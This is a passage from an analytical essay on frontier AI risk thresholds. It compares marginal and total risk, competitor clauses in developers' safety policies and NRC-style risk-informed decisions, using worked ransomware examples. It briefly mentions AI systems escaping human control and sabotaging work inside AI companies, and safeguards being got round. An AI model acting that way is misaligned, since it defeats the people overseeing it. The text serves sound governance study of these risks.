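| What criminals would have without the new model | Chance that they would have succeeded anyway | Risk the model adds | Limit of 0.15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology of 2023 | 0.05% | 0.35 points | Fails |
| Today's search engines and free models | 0.20% | 0.20 points | Fails |
| The same, plus the developer's last model | 0.30% | 0.10 points | Passes |
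| All of these, plus a rival's comparable model | 0.38% | 0.02 points | Passes |

A developer that can choose its baseline after seeing the estimates will usually find one that lets it release the model. This is a practical worry because developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they refer to, as Alaga and Chen (2025) found when they reviewed them in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. Alaga and Chen distinguish a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available.

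For some risks, the pre-AI baseline is zero. Murray and colleagues point out that loss of control over an AI system has no baseline in the usual sense. Nobody can lose control of an advanced AI system in a world without one, so the added risk relative to that world equals the total risk.

Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model", which is an unusually demanding test. If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, the scenario could occur with only one of them, so neither model meets the test, even if the two releases together make a catastrophe far more likely. Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to asbestos cases. If a worker spends time in five mines, and exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer, each mine owner can argue that its own precautions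 would have made no difference, but some courts hold all the owners liable anyway.

### Stating the increase in absolute terms

A release that raises the yearly risk of an attack from 2% to 2.1% increases it by 5%, while one that raises it from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles it. Yet both add about one extra attack every thousand years. A claim that a model "doubles the risk" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the risk was before.

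A relative limit also becomes looser as the baseline risk rises. If it lets each release raise the risk by up to 10%, a developer may add 0.01 percentage points when the baseline is 0.1%, but 0.2 points when it is 2%. Koessler and colleagues avoid this by stating their example risk threshold in percentage points.

Ratios are still useful as evidence, and a ratio from a laboratory trial may hold across several kinds of attacker. But the developer has to multiply the ratio by a baseline, an estimate of how often attackers succeed without the model, before comparing the result with a limit.

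### What the decision changes

The main argument for using added risk is that a decision should depend on what it changes. If the developer withholds its model in the 2% world, the chance of an attack stays at 2%. A strict limit on total risk would block the model and make people only slightly safer. It could even make them less safe. A model that helped defenders fix their software might lower the risk from 2% to 1.8%, but the limit would still block it because 1.8% is too high.

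Added risk is also easier to measure than total risk, because trials can provide some direct evidence of how much a model helps. The Frontier Model Forum reports that safety frameworks are especially useful where a model adds risk instead of only matching the effectiveness of existing tools.

Supporters of open-weight models often argue that a model should add little risk if it copies abilities that are already cheap and widely available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this argument by scaling oversight to how an open model compares with the best closed models. Open models that exceed them would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and monitoring after release. Those that match them would get standardised tests, and those well below them would get simpler tests and rely on self-governance by the community and industry.

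But the scale compares abilities, and equally capable models can pose different risks because a criminal can remove an open model's safeguards. An open model somewhat below the frontier could therefore add more risk than a closed model at the frontier. The framework acknowledges that a comparison at the time of release doesn't establish how much harm an open model could cause later.

### How small steps add up

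The best-known objection is that a series of acceptable increases can produce an unacceptable total. The rule allows each release to add up to 0.15 percentage points to the risk just before it. Suppose the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack starts at 0.5%, and five companies each release a model that adds 0.14 points. The rule allows all five releases, and the yearly chance rises to 1.2%.

| Release | Total risk before | Total risk after | Added by this release | Added since the start |
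|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50% | 0.64% | 0.14 points | 0.14 points |
| 2 | 0.64% | 0.78% | 0.14 points | 0.28 points |
| 3 | 0.78% | 0.92% | 0.14 points | 0.42 points |
| 4 | 0.92% | 1.06% | 0.14 points | 0.56 points |
| 5 | 1.06% | 1.20% | 0.14 points | 0.70 points |

Every release passes, but the total risk exceeds 1% at the fourth. Six more releases like these would take it just past 2%. Alaga and Chen warn of this outcome if developers move towards post-AI baselines, and Williams and colleagues call it the "boiling frog" problem.

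The total would climb faster under a relative rule. If each release raised the risk by 28%, the first would again add 0.14 points, but the total after five would be 1.7% instead of 1.2%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the full version of the Berkeley proposals, warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk. Under a limit in percentage points, risk grows only in proportion to the number of releases, but it still rises faster each year if companies release more models every year. The Berkeley recommendations accept comparisons with other models as one measure of a release's added risk, but not the only one.

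A fixed baseline would stop the rise early. If the companies had to measure every increase from the original 0.5%, the second release would already fail. But a fixed baseline gives up the main advantage of added risk. The fourth company can't undo what the first three did, and the total stays at 0.92% even if it holds its model back. It might fairly ask why it should bear the whole burden of a problem that others mostly caused.

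Total and added risk serve different needs, so it seems best to consider both together, as American nuclear regulators do. Alaga and Chen want developers to state which baseline they use, to be more open about the factors behind the risk, and to be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last is the hardest because companies would have to tighten safeguards on models already in use, which they can't do once they have published a model's weights.

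The LessWrong discussion *marginal risk is bs* shows how far apart the two measures can be. One participant argues that with three to ten frontier developers, each one's added risk should be at least a third to a tenth of the total. A reply gives the example of three developers with independent risks of 80% each. If 80% is the chance that a developer causes a catastrophe, the total risk is 99.2% with all three developers and 96% with two. Each developer could truthfully claim to add only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total, even though a catastrophe is almost certain.

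### The French transport rule

European transport regulators have long used a stricter rule to compare new systems with old ones. The French principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good") requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. If all five releases in the table had met this standard, the total would still be 0.5%.

The word "globally" allows some trade-offs. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar principle, "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept a new risk if it reduces other risks by at least as much. For example, a rail operator could accept more injuries at the doors of driverless trains if the trains prevented at least as much harm from collisions.

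A rule like this works well when the new system replaces the old one. A new train carries roughly the same passengers on the same line, so if it is as safe as the old train, the total risk doesn't rise. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to AI systems that take over an existing process. It proposes comparing the system directly with the process it replaces, because the correct answers needed to measure either one's error rate are often unavailable. But a frontier model usually joins the models already in use and lets people do new things, so ten models that are each as safe as the first could cause ten times as many accidents.

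GAMAB also compares a new system with the state of the art, whereas a developer that compares itself with competitors may choose the least careful one. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

### Clauses about competitors

Several AI companies have nevertheless given themselves this option. Williams and colleagues found that 13 organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six of these referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

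OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

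Google DeepMind's version is less specific. In February 2025 it said its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025, but still said it might lower the security around a model that was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. It added that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry uses them.

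This reasoning is plausible for deliberate misuse. If a terrorist can get the same help from an unprotected model, protecting a second one may achieve little. But as Williams and colleagues explain, this holds only if the terrorist knows about the unprotected model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using the two together. They think the last condition is unlikely to be met because models have different strengths.

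Matching a rival's weaker safeguards still adds to the risk of accidents, because the number of accidents depends on how many people use each model. Suppose a developer and its rival each handle 100 million conversations a month. The rival's model gives dangerous health advice in one conversation in 100,000, and the developer's in one in a million, for a total of 1,100 cases a month. If the developer relaxes its safeguards to match the rival, the total rises to 2,000. Similarly, two models that each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control carry almost twice the risk of one.

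The clauses also depend on facts that companies may not be able to find out. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards while it was still working out whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. Judging a competitor's model is harder, since its developer may keep some safeguards secret. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than its competitor's should prevent a race to the bottom if everyone judges correctly. But if two companies had the same clause and each underestimated the other's safeguards, both could keep lowering their own while believing they were more careful than the other.

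According to Williams and colleagues, the code of practice for the EU's AI Act appears to let companies compare their protection against theft with that of open models, but it is less clear whether they may do the same for other safeguards.

### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. But the policy's first version, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and from October 2024 it could consider lowering them if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

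Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the pledge. It separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

| Ability or use of the model | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve existing filters, access controls and security; expects to meet the recommendation | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
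| Helps expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Extend existing protections to more uses; propose policies for early detection | Make the same argument for well-resourced teams, probably with much stronger security |
| Has the access and skill to sabotage important work, especially inside AI companies | Report on abilities, behaviour and monitoring; expects to meet the recommendation | Make a strong argument that AI systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
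| Automates or greatly speeds up the work of top research teams | Research new security methods, log and analyse all critical development work, test alignment and safeguards, get outside review; no guarantee of safety | Make a strong argument covering state-backed users, company insiders up to the chief executive, and the models themselves |

Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the third column alone. It will publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for its own work, but says these are not "hard commitments".

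Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of its public models and any internal models that pose significant additional risks. For each type of threat, the report gives the evidence about the models' abilities and behaviour, the safeguards and the remaining risk. Anthropic must then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Outside review is compulsory only if the report covers models in the last row of the table and the public version leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk.

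Risk Reports must cover both total and added risk. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. If it finds that the industry's total risk is high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish what it knows about competitors' abilities and safeguards, and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors, as well as from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

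Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, Anthropic says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the paused company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic admits this has not yet happened, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

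Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that all close competitors can make that argument, it will wait until it matches them. Neither promise covers a close competitor with weak safeguards, the situation in which a promise to pause would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage.

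### Objections and later versions

Zvi Mowshowitz's strongest objection, in his blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is that nothing in the policy stops a release. Anthropic promises to make a good argument, but it also decides what counts as one and can change the policy at any time. He thinks the old safety levels mattered because they forced the company either to do something expensive or to admit that it hadn't. People made important decisions based on the earlier promise, he adds, and a company that no longer promises to pause may not maintain the practical ability to do so. He also notes that cyberattacks are no longer on the list of thresholds, although OpenAI and Google both test for them. Anthropic's table would therefore have no row for the imaginary developer's main worry.

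GovAI is less critical and points out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards. Anthropic has also since held back without having promised to. For example, it delayed the pretraining of new models by six weeks in 2026. That supports its claim that it can still act cautiously, though a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause while a competitor catches up.

Anthropic's argument is strongest for misuse, because criminals can switch to a competitor's model. It is weaker for loss of control, where each developer is another possible source of disaster and a pause by one would remove some risk directly. The company could reply that its safety research prevents more risk than its models add. This may be true, but it is much harder to check than a single model's abilities, and Anthropic has an interest in believing it.

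Anthropic has since revised the policy several times (Anthropic's update log, 2026). Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Later that month, version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and veto the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

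Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, says that the company would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases that its commitments don't cover. Its threshold for new weapons is whether a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists, and it suggests the best AI models of 2023 as a fixed baseline. Because the baseline is fixed, a competitor's new model doesn't change whether Anthropic's model has crossed the threshold, although it can still be one of Anthropic's reasons for releasing a model that has.

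## How an uncertain estimate should count in a decision

A company that has set a limit and a baseline still has to decide how to use an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of three. It can make a risk-based decision, using the estimate alone to hold back any model over the limit and release any model under it. Or it can make a risk-informed decision, which also takes into account factors such as how many layers of safeguards it has and which dangers it couldn't measure.

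### A model that passes and fails the same limit

The imaginary developer's experts guessed that its new model would add $26 million a year to the damage from ransomware. Suppose that, besides its limit on billion-dollar attacks, the developer allows no model to add more than $30 million a year to the expected damage from this kind of crime. The new model seems to meet that limit.

However, the experts are unsure about every factor behind the $26 million. When the developer simulates all the factors together, half the results fall below $26 million, and 90% fall between about $8 million and $85 million. They roughly follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. The $26 million is then as likely to be three times too high as three times too low, but those two mistakes involve very different amounts of money. In one case the true figure is about $9 million,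 which is $17 million less than the estimate. In the other it is $78 million, which is $52 million more. The large upward errors pull the mean above the median:

mean = median × e^(σ²/2) = 26 × e^(0.72²/2) ≈ $34 million

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms, and the experts' range implies a value of about 0.72. The chance that the true figure exceeds $30 million is about 42%.

The median is below the limit and the mean is above it, so "no more than $30 million" isn't a usable rule until the developer says which statistic the limit applies to.

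| Statistic that must stay below $30 million | Value for this model | Result | Highest median that would pass, with the same spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $26 million | Passes | $30 million |
| Mean | $34 million | Fails | $23 million |
| 80th percentile | $48 million | Fails | $16 million |
| 95th percentile | $85 million | Fails | $9 million |

A developer that chooses the statistic after seeing the results will probably choose the median. A rule based on the mean gives the developer a reason to improve its estimates, which a rule based on the median does not. If further research halved σ and left the median at $26 million, the mean would fall to $28 million and the model would pass.

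### How the NRC uses uncertain estimates

American nuclear regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. A plant's owner may ask to change the plant's licence, for example to test certain valves less often, and the change may make an accident slightly more likely. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018) sets out how the agency judges such requests. It is better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174 and was first issued in 1998.

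The guide has five principles. A change should comply with existing regulations, unless the owner is asking for an exemption. It should preserve defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection in case one fails. It should leave enough margin between what the equipment can withstand and what it is likely to face. Any increase in risk should be small. The owner should monitor the effects afterwards. The numerical limits apply only to the fourth principle, so a change with an excellent risk estimate can still fail any of the other four.

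How large an increase the NRC will consider depends on how risky the plant already is:

| Increase in the yearly chance of core damage | What the owner must show about the plant's total |
|---|---|
| Below 10^-6 | Usually nothing, but if the total may be well above 10^-4, the owner should look for ways to reduce it |
| 10^-6 to 10^-5 | That the total is below 10^-4 |
| Above 10^-5 | The NRC doesn't normally consider the change |

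Suppose two plants want to make the same change, which would raise each plant's estimated risk by 4 × 10^-6 a year. The plant with a total risk of 3 × 10^-5 may apply, but the one at 2 × 10^-4 normally may not. Seventeen changes of this size would bring the safer plant almost to 10^-4, so the NRC also wants owners to track the combined effect of their changes. A second set of limits, each ten times lower, covers accidents that release a lot of radioactivity before people nearby can evacuate.

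The NRC says owners should compare the mean estimate with these limits. But it treats the limits as approximate and deliberately blurs the lines between the regions in its charts. The closer a result comes to a limit, the more evidence the agency expects. An owner whose estimate is near or slightly over a limit should explain which accidents contribute most to the estimate and how realistically the analysts modelled them. The owner should also describe the benefits of the change and say whether a version with less added risk would be practical.

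Using the mean accounts only for uncertainty in the model's inputs, such as how often a pump fails. The model itself may also be wrong, for instance about how operators behave in an emergency, so the NRC wants owners to repeat the calculation under other reasonable assumptions and check that the change generally stays in the same region. If the analysis may have left something out, owners can extend it, accept a stricter limit, or design the change so that it doesn't affect the parts of the plant they haven't analysed.

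AI developers could copy that last method. The range of $8 million to $85 million covers only attacks the imaginary developer's experts thought of. If the experts had studied criminals who ask the model for advice, but not criminals who let it run attacks by itself, the developer could release the model without the tools it needs to act on other computers.

### Stricter rules for owners who approve their own changes

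The NRC's flexibility does not extend to the changes that owners may approve themselves without asking the agency first. For those changes, owners must treat the limits as exact. If the estimate is over the limit, the owner cannot approve the change and has to bring the case to the NRC.

*Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the NRC's chairman, reviews a draft rule that takes the same approach. The rule would let owners use risk estimates more directly when they decide whether a change needs the NRC's approval. The added chance of core damage would have to be below 5 × 10^-7 a year, half of the guide's lowest boundary, and the total chance below 10^-4 a year. Owners would still have to maintain defence in depth and engineering margins.

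Another part of the draft uses the upper end of the range instead of the mean to decide which events, such as a burst pipe, a plant's safety equipment must be able to handle. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an event would be included if the upper 95% bound on its frequency was at least once in 10,000 years. An event that analysts expect once in 25,000 years would therefore be included if it might plausibly happen once in 5,000 years. This seems reasonable, because designers may not prepare at all for an event that is left out.

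### Whether weak estimates are worth using

*How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (Apostolakis, 2003), published in *Risk Analysis* the following year, is the best-known defence of the risk-informed approach. Apostolakis, an MIT professor who sat on that same advisory committee, argues that responsible organisations never base a safety decision on the numbers alone. Critics call the results too uncertain to use, but he replies that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone does the analysis, and that decision-makers will do better with numbers that independent experts have reviewed.

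He thinks an assessment is mainly valuable for showing how a system can fail. For example, engineers using a traditional method to study the space shuttle's auxiliary power units had listed 106 possible failures as critical items. A quantitative study found that just 20 scenarios made up 99% of the risk of losing the crew or the vehicle, and that two of those were not on the list. That finding would be useful even if the estimate of the total risk was poor.

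Apostolakis also argues that decision-makers shouldn't use a risk assessment until independent experts have reviewed it. He praises analysts for refusing to treat software as a "black box" and assign it a failure rate based on dubious assumptions. He thinks engineers should guard against software errors by testing heavily and running several different programs. A frontier model is much more of a black box than the control software he had in mind, so he might well have objected to a figure like 0.4%.

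Rae, Alexander and McDermid argue in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* that there isn't enough evidence that quantitative risk assessment in general is fit for purpose. Its defenders usually blame failures on bad assessments, but Rae and colleagues point out that this only helps if people can reliably tell bad assessments from good ones.

Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, supports risk analysis but objects to fixed limits. He and Jan Erik Vinnem made the case in *On the Use of Risk Acceptance Criteria in the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry* (2005). They thought that limits encouraged companies to aim for a pass when they should have been looking for the best design. Suppose the imaginary developer can cut the mean added damage from $34 million to $29 million with a cheap filter, or to $10 million with a filter that costs slightly more. The limit gives it no reason to buy the better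 one. (The ALARP principle partly solves this, because it can require further reductions below the limit.)

Aven also argues that a risk estimate is a judgement based on what the analysts know, not a measurement. Two competent teams could estimate the same model's risk at $20 million and $40 million without either making a mistake. If the limit is $30 million, the decision depends on which team the developer hired. Aven would have managers compare the options, consider the estimates and the assumptions behind them, and take responsibility for the choice.

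This advice suits an oil company that has several platform designs to choose from and managers who may have to answer for an accident. It is harder to apply to a company deciding whether to release its most profitable product, where most of the potential victims are strangers and a limit would restrict bad judgement as well as good.

### Wrongly stopping and wrongly proceeding

A developer with an uncertain estimate can make two mistakes: releasing a model that is over the limit, or holding back a model that is under it. How cautious it should be depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose a wrong release is *k* times as costly as a wrong stop, and *p* is the chance that the model is over the limit. Holding the model back is the better choice if

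p × k > 1 − p, or equivalently p > 1 ÷ (1 + k).

If wrongly releasing the model is as bad as wrongly holding it back, the developer should release it, because the 42% probability is below the 50% cut-off. If wrongly releasing it is four times as bad, the cut-off falls to 20%, and the developer should hold it back.

Each percentile in the earlier table therefore implies a value of *k*. Using the median means treating the two mistakes as equally bad, using the 80th percentile means treating a wrong release as four times as bad, and using the 95th means treating it as 19 times as bad. A company that picks a percentile also chooses one of these ratios, even if nobody there has considered the ratio.

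The mean takes account of how far the damage might exceed the limit. The formula, by contrast, counts true figures of $31 million and $300 million alike as "over", though the second is much worse. If the developer chose $30 million because it thinks the model's benefits are worth about that much, the mean is the natural statistic, because it lets the developer compare expected harm with benefit.

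The ratio *k* also varies between decisions about the same model. A wrong stop may deprive people of a useful product, including security staff who would have used it to fix flaws. But the stop is often temporary, and a developer that waits a month for better tests loses much less than one that abandons the model. A wrong release is much harder to correct if the company has published the weights. Koessler and colleagues suggest a larger safety margin where the harm is more serious and harder to reverse.

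### Safety margins

A safety margin builds this caution into the rule in advance. If the imaginary developer works only with medians, it could require a median below $9 million, which would leave at most about a 5% chance of exceeding the $30 million limit.

A fixed margin protects people less as the estimates become more uncertain. Suppose the developer halves its limit, so that the median has to be below $15 million. A model that just passes has a 17% chance of exceeding $30 million if the experts' uncertainty is the same as before, and a 32% chance if σ is twice as large. The margin should therefore grow with the uncertainty. This is inconvenient for developers because they usually understand their newest models least.

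The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign the code to sort each major risk into tiers, which they define mainly by what a model can do. When they decide whether the risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that allows for three sources of error. The model may become more dangerous after the assessment, for instance because users find ways to get more out of it. The assessment may be wrong, perhaps because testers failed to bring out the model's full abilities. The safeguards may also work less well than expected, since people may get round them or switch them off.

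These are sensible things to allow for, and the last two match weaknesses in the imaginary developer's estimate. But the code doesn't specify how large the margin must be, only that it should suit the risk. Suppose a developer thinks a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 80% of a set of hacking tasks. The developer might add safeguards at 75% or at 40%, and could describe either as including a margin. The requirement is most useful for making the developer explain its choice.

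### When nobody trusts the distribution

All this assumes that the experts' range is roughly right. For some risks, such as loss of control over an AI system, there may be no range that most experts would accept, in which case both the mean and the 95th percentile are meaningless.

Robust decision-making is a method for such cases. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They advise decision-makers to test each option in many possible futures and find one that does acceptably well in most of them, rather than look for the best choice in the most likely future.

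Suppose the imaginary developer has three theories about how much damage a full release would add, and can't say how likely each one is. A full release would bring $50 million a year in benefits. Releasing the model only to vetted customers would bring $30 million and add a fifth as much damage.

| Option | Net benefit if a full release adds $10 million of damage | If it adds $30 million | If it adds $200 million | Largest regret |
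|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | $40 million | $20 million | −$150 million | $150 million |
| Vetted customers only | $28 million | $24 million | −$10 million | $12 million |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | $40 million |

Regret is the gap between an option's result and the best result available in the same future. The limited release is the best option in only one of the three futures, but its regret is small in the other two.

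A weakness of this method is that the answer depends on which futures are in the table. If the developer added a future with $1 billion of damage, the limited release would lose $170 million in it, and not releasing the model would have the smallest regret. To address this, Lempert and his colleagues use a computer to generate a very large number of futures and search for the conditions in which an option fails. In this example, the limited release stops being worthwhile once a full release would do more than $150 million of damage. The experts can then discuss whether damage that large is plausible, which is easier than agreeing on a probability distribution.

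Precaution is another response. *A New Approach to Risk Evaluation and Management* (Klinke and Renn, 2002) argues that different kinds of risk need different strategies. Regulators can use ordinary risk assessment where they know roughly how bad the harm would be, even if its probability is uncertain. The paper recommends precaution where both the probability and the extent of the harm are very uncertain, or where the harm would be widespread and irreversible. It prioritizes public discussion where people mainly disagree about values or don't take a delayed danger seriously.

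Under this scheme, ordinary assessment can handle ransomware, while loss of control seems to call for precaution. Short of a ban, precaution can mean limiting a technology to certain places or users, watching it closely, and preferring reversible steps. The NRC similarly expects owners to introduce a change in phases when they are less certain of its effects. The usual objection is that caution has risks too. For example, a developer that held back a model good at fixing software could leave hospitals open to attack. Phased release partly answers this objection because some defenders get the model early.

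### What is wrong with risk matrices

Organisations that distrust exact numbers often use a risk matrix like Wisakanto and colleagues', a grid that rates each combination of likelihood and severity as, for example, "low" or "high". The American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox proved in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that matrices can introduce errors of their own, so calling a risk "medium" is not necessarily safer than estimating it at $34 million.

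A simple risk matrix might divide likelihood at 50% and damage at $50 million, rating a risk as low if it is below both thresholds, high if it is above both, and medium otherwise. An attack with a 35% chance of doing $40 million of damage has an expected cost of $14 million, and the matrix rates it low. An attack with a 70% chance of doing $5 million of damage has an expected cost of $3.5 million, and the matrix rates it medium. A developer following the matrix would deal with the smaller risk first.

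Cox showed that a risk matrix can rank risks less accurately than random choice if the more likely harms tend to be milder. Cybercrime follows this pattern. He also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

One of his short proofs assumes that risk is likelihood multiplied by severity, and requires only that a matrix never give its top rating to a risk smaller than one with its bottom rating. The row for the lowest likelihoods includes likelihoods arbitrarily close to zero, so every cell in that row, however severe the harm, contains some risks that are almost nil. These are smaller than some of the risks with the bottom rating, so no cell in the row can have the top rating.

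Yet a safety team may well want to give its top rating to a very unlikely global catastrophe. It can avoid this fault by setting a minimum likelihood for the lowest band, such as one in a million, and leaving out anything less likely. Narrower bands also reduce the errors. But a team that can sort likelihoods into many narrow bands can probably give a numerical range, which would contain more information.

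### When a weak estimate is a convenient excuse

Koessler and colleagues advise that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, which makes sense because the evidence is weak. It would be odd to cancel a useful model because its mean risk estimate was $31 million rather than $29 million, when another group of experts could easily have produced either figure.

But it also lets a company explain away a bad result. Koessler and colleagues say a company might keep a capability threshold even after finding that it may permit too much risk, because the capability brings large benefits or because the company has good reasons to think the estimate is unreliable. Nearly every estimate of risk from frontier AI is currently unreliable, so a company could use the second reason every time.

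A company can wrongly clear a model for release without lying. Its staff will naturally look harder for mistakes in an estimate that would stop a release than in one that would permit it. Suppose a model is over the risk limit, and each analysis has a 30% chance of wrongly putting it under. If the company repeats the analysis until the model passes, with at most three attempts, the model has a 66% chance of passing, assuming the errors are independent.

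The NRC's example supports Koessler and colleagues less than it appears to. NRC staff can treat a limit as approximate because they don't own the plant, but the limit is firm when owners approve their own changes. AI developers mostly approve their own releases, so the firm limit is the closest nuclear precedent. The other considerations in the NRC's guide are also mostly additional safety requirements, whereas Koessler and colleagues expect a company to consider its own business risks and whether a competitor is about to release a similar model.

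However, a firm limit would give the company more reason to understate the risk, which is easy to do when the estimate is based on expert opinions. Koessler and colleagues suggest using more assessors, including outsiders, and asking each about only one step of an attack, so that nobody can easily steer the overall estimate. Regulators could also make their own estimates.

A reasonable compromise is to let the number determine the procedure but not always the outcome. This is mandatory escalation. The board or regulator that the company has to notify could also have the power to veto the release, as Koessler and colleagues suggest. The imaginary developer might adopt these rules before it runs its analysis:

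| Result | What happens |
|---|---|
| 95th percentile below $30 million | The product team may release the model |
| Mean below $30 million, but 95th percentile above it | Outside experts review the estimate before release |
| Mean between $30 million and $100 million | Release requires a written case and the board's approval, and the developer informs the regulator |
| Mean above $100 million | No release |

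The model goes to the board because the mean estimate is $34 million. Board members may still approve it, but they have to say why, and the product team can't avoid the meeting by calling the estimate unreliable. At the top and bottom of the table, the decision depends only on the estimate, because even a poor estimate is unlikely to be wrong by enough to change the outcome. For the written case, the developer could use the NRC's list of what owners should explain when they are close to a limit. The developer should also have to report every analysis it ran, including the ones that failed.

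Escalation takes time, and it works only if those who make the final decision are willing to refuse release. A company's directors may know little about cybersecurity, and they share its interest in releasing the model. A published record of their decisions would help outsiders judge whether the limit has any effect. If 20 models over the limit have gone to the board and it has approved them all, the limit probably has no effect.

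## Capability thresholds as stand-ins for risk limits

The imaginary developer's escalation rules require an estimate of the added damage for every new model. Murray and colleagues needed nine experts and up to a month to make estimates for one kind of ransomware attack. Few developers could do that before every release. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that better reasoning methods let it improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it needs tests that can keep pace.

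A developer can automate capability tests, repeat them for each version of a model, and run them without guessing how many criminals will attempt an attack. The NRC made a similar choice when it gave nuclear plants an objective for core damage, which engineers can estimate more easily than deaths. But the NRC knew roughly how core damage leads to deaths, whereas an AI developer has to work out how a test score leads to harm. The indirect method that Koessler and colleagues recommend is meant to do this.

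### From a risk limit to a test score

The developer doesn't want any model to add more than $30 million a year to the expected damage from ransomware. In the worked example, criminals with the new model make 300 attacks a year and get into the network in 60% of them. They then reach the important machines with probability *p*, lock the files in a tenth of those cases, and do $5 million of damage each time. Without the model, they would do $10 million of damage a year. If everything except *p* stays fixed:

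added damage = (300 × 0.6 × p × 0.1 × $5 million) − $10 million = ($90 million × p) − $10 million

This reaches $30 million when *p* is about 0.44. The new model's *p* is 0.4, which gives the familiar $26 million.

The developer can't observe *p* either, so it needs a test that tracks it. Suppose it has 100 tasks in which a model must move from one machine to another inside a practice network. Its experts judge that a model that solves 50 of them would give criminals a 0.4 chance of reaching the important machines, and that every 10 further tasks would add 0.05. A chance of 0.44 then corresponds to 58 tasks, which is the capability threshold. The new model solves 50, so it is below the threshold.

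The link between score and probability is the weakest part of the calculation. If one expert thinks that solving 59 tasks implies a probability of 0.35 and another thinks it implies 0.55, the added damage at the threshold is $21.5 million by the first estimate and $39.5 million by the second. The threshold also depends on which statistic the limit applies to. The developer has used its best guesses, which are medians. If the limit applied to the mean and the experts' uncertainty were unchanged, the median would have to stay below $23 million. The threshold would then fall to 44 tasks, and the new model would exceed it.

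Holding the other inputs fixed also makes the threshold too lenient. A model good enough to raise *p* to 0.44 would probably be better at getting into networks too. If the chance of getting in had risen from 0.6 to 0.65, the added damage at 59 tasks would be $33 million.

Koessler and colleagues would use the same risk model to choose the safeguards. If a filter removed a third of the added damage, the developer wouldn't reach its $30 million limit until *p* was about 0.61, or 92 tasks. The developer could therefore require the filter from 59 tasks upwards and a stronger safeguard from 92.

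### When attackers or defences change

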